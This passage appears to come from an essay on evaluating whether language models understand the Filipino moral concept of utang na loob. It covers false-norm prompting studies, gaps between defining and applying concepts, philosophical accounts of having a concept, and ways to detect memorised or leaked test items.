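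When the prompt included the country and the true norm, accuracy was nearly perfect. But the true norm nearly states the answer, and the models usually followed the contradictory norm too, so swapping it in for the true one lowered accuracy by 54 to 69 points. Success after the tester states a rule therefore shows mainly that a model can apply a stated rule, not that it knew the rule beforehand or would recognise a false one.

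A model that follows a false rule may still have known the true one. While Llama and Gemma generated advice, Arif and colleagues blocked the parts of each model that produce the answer from receiving information from the words of the contradictory norm. They did this separately for cases that the model had answered correctly when given only the country.

| Answers that fit the true norm, despite a contradictory norm in the prompt | Llama | Gemma |
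|---|---|---|
| Correct from the country alone | 25.5% | 17.6% |
| The same cases, contradictory norm blocked | 88.9% | 85.7% |
| Incorrect from the country alone | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| The same cases, contradictory norm blocked | 13.9% | 25.8% |

Blocking the false norm usually restored the right answer when the model had already learned it, but helped much less when it hadn't. The false norm had overridden what the models had learned without erasing it. Testers who can't look inside a model can leave the norm out of the prompt instead, which gave almost the same overall results as blocking it.

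The apparent source of the norm mattered more than its truth. When the researchers attributed the contradictory norm to a guide to local customs, only 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' answers resisted it. When the user expressed doubt about it instead, 43.2% to 91.0% resisted it.

Fine-tuning on good answers for each country improved the models' advice when the prompt named only the country, but made them resist false norms even less. Adding examples that corrected false norms raised resistance above 85%, including for countries left out of the training, but made the models slightly worse at following true norms. Resistance to a false norm thus depends partly on how a model treats claims in a prompt, regardless of what it has learned about the culture. The study covers three fairly small open models and English prompts, and larger systems may resist more.

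A tester can learn more about a model's grasp of utang na loob by asking about cases the rule doesn't settle. Suppose the prompt states that "someone who received freely given help in a desperate time still owes the helper after paying it back". This settles whether Ana still owes Ramon, but not whether the debt extends to his daughter, or whether it arises when an official was only doing his job. The tester can then repeat the test with an invented name in place of "utang na loob" and no mention of the Philippines, so that the model can use only the rule and its general moral sense. If the model does better on the unsettled cases under the real name, it probably already knew something about utang na loob.

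### Defining without applying

Asking a language model to define the concept is a poor substitute for testing it with pairs. When a person gives a definition such as "a lasting debt to someone who helped you in a time of great need", it is often reasonable to infer that they have the concept, even if they failed to use it. That inference is much weaker for language models, as *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) found by comparing definitions with use.

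The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then gave it three tasks on that concept.

- **Classifying.** The model decides whether an example is a true instance of the concept. The published failure rate is 0.55, but on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. The models gave the wrong answer about 27.5% of the time.
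- **Generating.** The model produces an example that meets certain conditions. It failed 40% of the time.
- **Editing.** The model changes an example so that it does or doesn't fit the concept. It failed 40% of the time here too.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, filled the gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that no human who gave that explanation would make that mistake.

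The models date from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the rates are probably out of date. Even among these models the rates varied widely, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generating tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%. The researchers didn't give the tasks to a comparison group of people, though they present examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make. People could also disagree about some of the labels, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

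Even so, a good definition of utang na loob rules out only that the phrase is unknown to the model.

### Whether a model that fails can still have the concept

Philosophers disagree about whether someone who defines a concept well but misapplies it has the concept. Christopher Peacocke, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), holds that each concept has a possession condition, which states what a thinker must be able to do with it. To have the concept *and*, for example, a thinker must find it compelling, without further reasons, to infer "it is raining and it is cold" from "it is raining" and "it is cold". Someone who didn't find that compelling would mean something else by the word.

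A possession condition for utang na loob might require a thinker to see freely given help in acute need as a reason to help later, even after repaying. On this view, a model that reliably excuses Ana in both versions lacks the concept and is applying the concept of gratitude instead.

The difficulty is deciding which verdicts belong in the condition. If the condition required the debt to cover the helper's children, any insider who thinks Ana owes the daughter nothing would count as lacking the concept too. A fair condition could include only verdicts that nearly all insiders share.

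Tyler Burge argued in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979) that people can have a concept they partly misunderstand. He imagined a patient who has many true beliefs about arthritis but also believes that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and the patient accepts the correction. For Burge, the patient had a false belief about arthritis all along, rather than a private concept that also covers thighs, because he meant by "arthritis" what his community means and deferred to people who knew better.

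By this standard, a model that fails Ana's pair might have the concept of utang na loob but be wrong about what it requires. Whether it has the concept depends largely on whether it defers to the community in the right way. Burge's patient gives up his belief because a doctor corrects him, and presumably wouldn't have done so because of a joke or a rumour. Deferring to a community takes more than accepting whatever the prompt claims, and the models that Arif and colleagues tested accepted false norms about as readily as true ones, especially when the prompt cited a guide.

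A tester can check this in a new session by giving the model either a true or a false version of a correction attributed to people from Batangas. A model that defers to the community's actual usage should accept the true correction, extend it to new cases and at least question the false one. Even that result wouldn't satisfy everyone, because philosophers also dispute whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community the way Burge's patient does.

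The two views are close. Peacocke accepts that we may properly credit a concept to someone who only partly grasps it and defers to others, even though that person doesn't meet the possession condition. The practical harm is also the same on both views, since Ana gets the wrong advice either way. They differ on how to describe the failure. Both philosophers could accept the finding that the model gave the verdict that fits gratitude on both cases in 42 of 80 pairs. Saying that the model lacks the concept of utang na loob takes Peacocke's side, and no score can settle that dispute.

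### What a pass rules out

A pass raises the opposite problem, because finitely many cases always fit more than one concept. Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. All their answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The past answers therefore can't show which rule the person was following. Kripke's sceptic also claims that no fact about the person could show it, but a tester doesn't need that stronger claim.

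Suppose that in every story in the test, the help came less than ten years ago. A model that passes may be applying utang na loob, or a concept just like it except that the debt lapses after ten years.

Many different concepts can fit the insiders' verdicts on every case tested. For example, five yes-or-no features, such as whether the need was acute and whether the beneficiary has repaid the help, combine into 2⁵ = 32 kinds of case. Each kind can receive either of two verdicts, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible concepts. A test that covers 12 of the 32 kinds leaves 20 open, so 2²⁰, or about a million, concepts fit all the tested verdicts. Testing all 32 kinds would leave only one concept, but a sixth feature would add 32 more kinds of case.

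Most of these concepts are absurd, and we don't expect a Filipino teenager to have learned one of them. Mancoridis and colleagues explain that a few questions are usually enough to test people because people misunderstand a concept in only a small number of predictable ways, and an examiner can choose questions that detect all of them. The same questions are a valid test of a language model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways.

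Their results suggest the models they tested did not. They simulated a stricter test that also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept. Models that passed did only modestly better on ten further questions.

A tester can name the plausible concepts and rule them out, but can't rule out every possible one. In every case in the table below, Ana refuses Ramon's daughter, and the question is whether her refusal is acceptable. The table includes gratitude and two other rules that a model might have learned. The verdicts are again only predictions.

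| | Money for surgery was a gift / a loan | Gift paid for surgery / a party | Neighbours hear of the refusal / nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utang na loob | no / yes | no / yes | no / no |
| Gratitude | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| "Never refuse someone who gave you a gift" | no / yes | no / no | no / no |
| "Avoid giving people cause to talk" | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |

The surgery pair by itself rules out only gratitude as an explanation. Changing what the gift paid for rules out a rule about gifts, and changing who hears of the refusal rules out a rule about gossip. A report of the results should therefore name the explanations that the pairs excluded. For example, the evidence can support the claim that the model doesn't treat utang na loob as gratitude, as a rule about gifts or as fear of gossip.

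To guard against rivals that nobody has thought of, insiders can supply new features that appear neither in the tester's list nor in the earlier pairs. For example, the helper may have died, forgotten the favour or since treated the beneficiary badly. If a model passes 30 pairs, each with a different new feature, its failure rate on such features is probably below about 10%, by the same rule as for a score of zero (3 divided by the number of pairs). This holds only if the insiders' choices resemble a random sample of what matters to the concept.

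On Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, we say that a child has learned addition once the child's answers agree with ours often enough, and we take it back if the child starts answering 5 to sums like 68 + 57. Insiders could likewise treat a model as using "utang na loob" the way they do for as long as its verdicts agree with theirs.

### Memorised ethnography and leaked items

Agreement is weaker evidence if the model was trained on the cases. Models have probably been trained on much of the published literature on utang na loob, including summaries of Kaut and Hollnsteiner, and may have been trained on the test itself if someone posted it online.

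A model can legitimately learn from ethnography, just as a student who reads Hollnsteiner and then judges new cases correctly has learned something about the concept. But a model may pass a pair only because it recalls the verdict on that particular story. To check for this, a tester can keep the characters and plot but change the feature that decides the case. For example, if the pair about Ana's surgery has leaked, the tester can write a version in which Ramon's gift paid for a party. The verdict should differ from the one in the original gift case, and a model that has merely linked Ana and Ramon with "not acceptable" will get it wrong.

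New pairs written after the model's training data ends are also useful. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their literary examples from poetry competitions held after each model's cutoff date. For moral concepts, insiders can describe recent, unpublished events from their own lives.

The tester then compares scores on the old and new pairs. If a model gets 80% of 80 old pairs right and 55% of 80 new ones, the difference is 25 points, with a margin of error of about 14 points. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, but the new pairs may be harder. To check, the tester can give both sets to a model whose training ended before anyone published the old pairs. If that model also does 25 points worse on the new pairs, difficulty explains the gap. If it does equally well on both, leaked items are the more likely cause.

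Automatic checks for copying are less conclusive. When He and colleagues trained models to avoid taboos, they kept only training questions whose similarity to the test questions was below a fixed limit. This filter removes near-copies, but a question with new wording can still depend on the same taboo. Similarity scores are an especially poor guide for minimal pairs, because the two cases have almost the same wording but opposite answers.

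Farid and colleagues searched the training data of one open model, OLMo 2 32B, for passages that matched its moral explanations. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers overlapped with the matching passages, and correct answers overlapped about as much as incorrect ones. This is evidence against the model having copied its correct judgments word for word. It could still have restated memorized verdicts in new words, which a search for matching text can't find.
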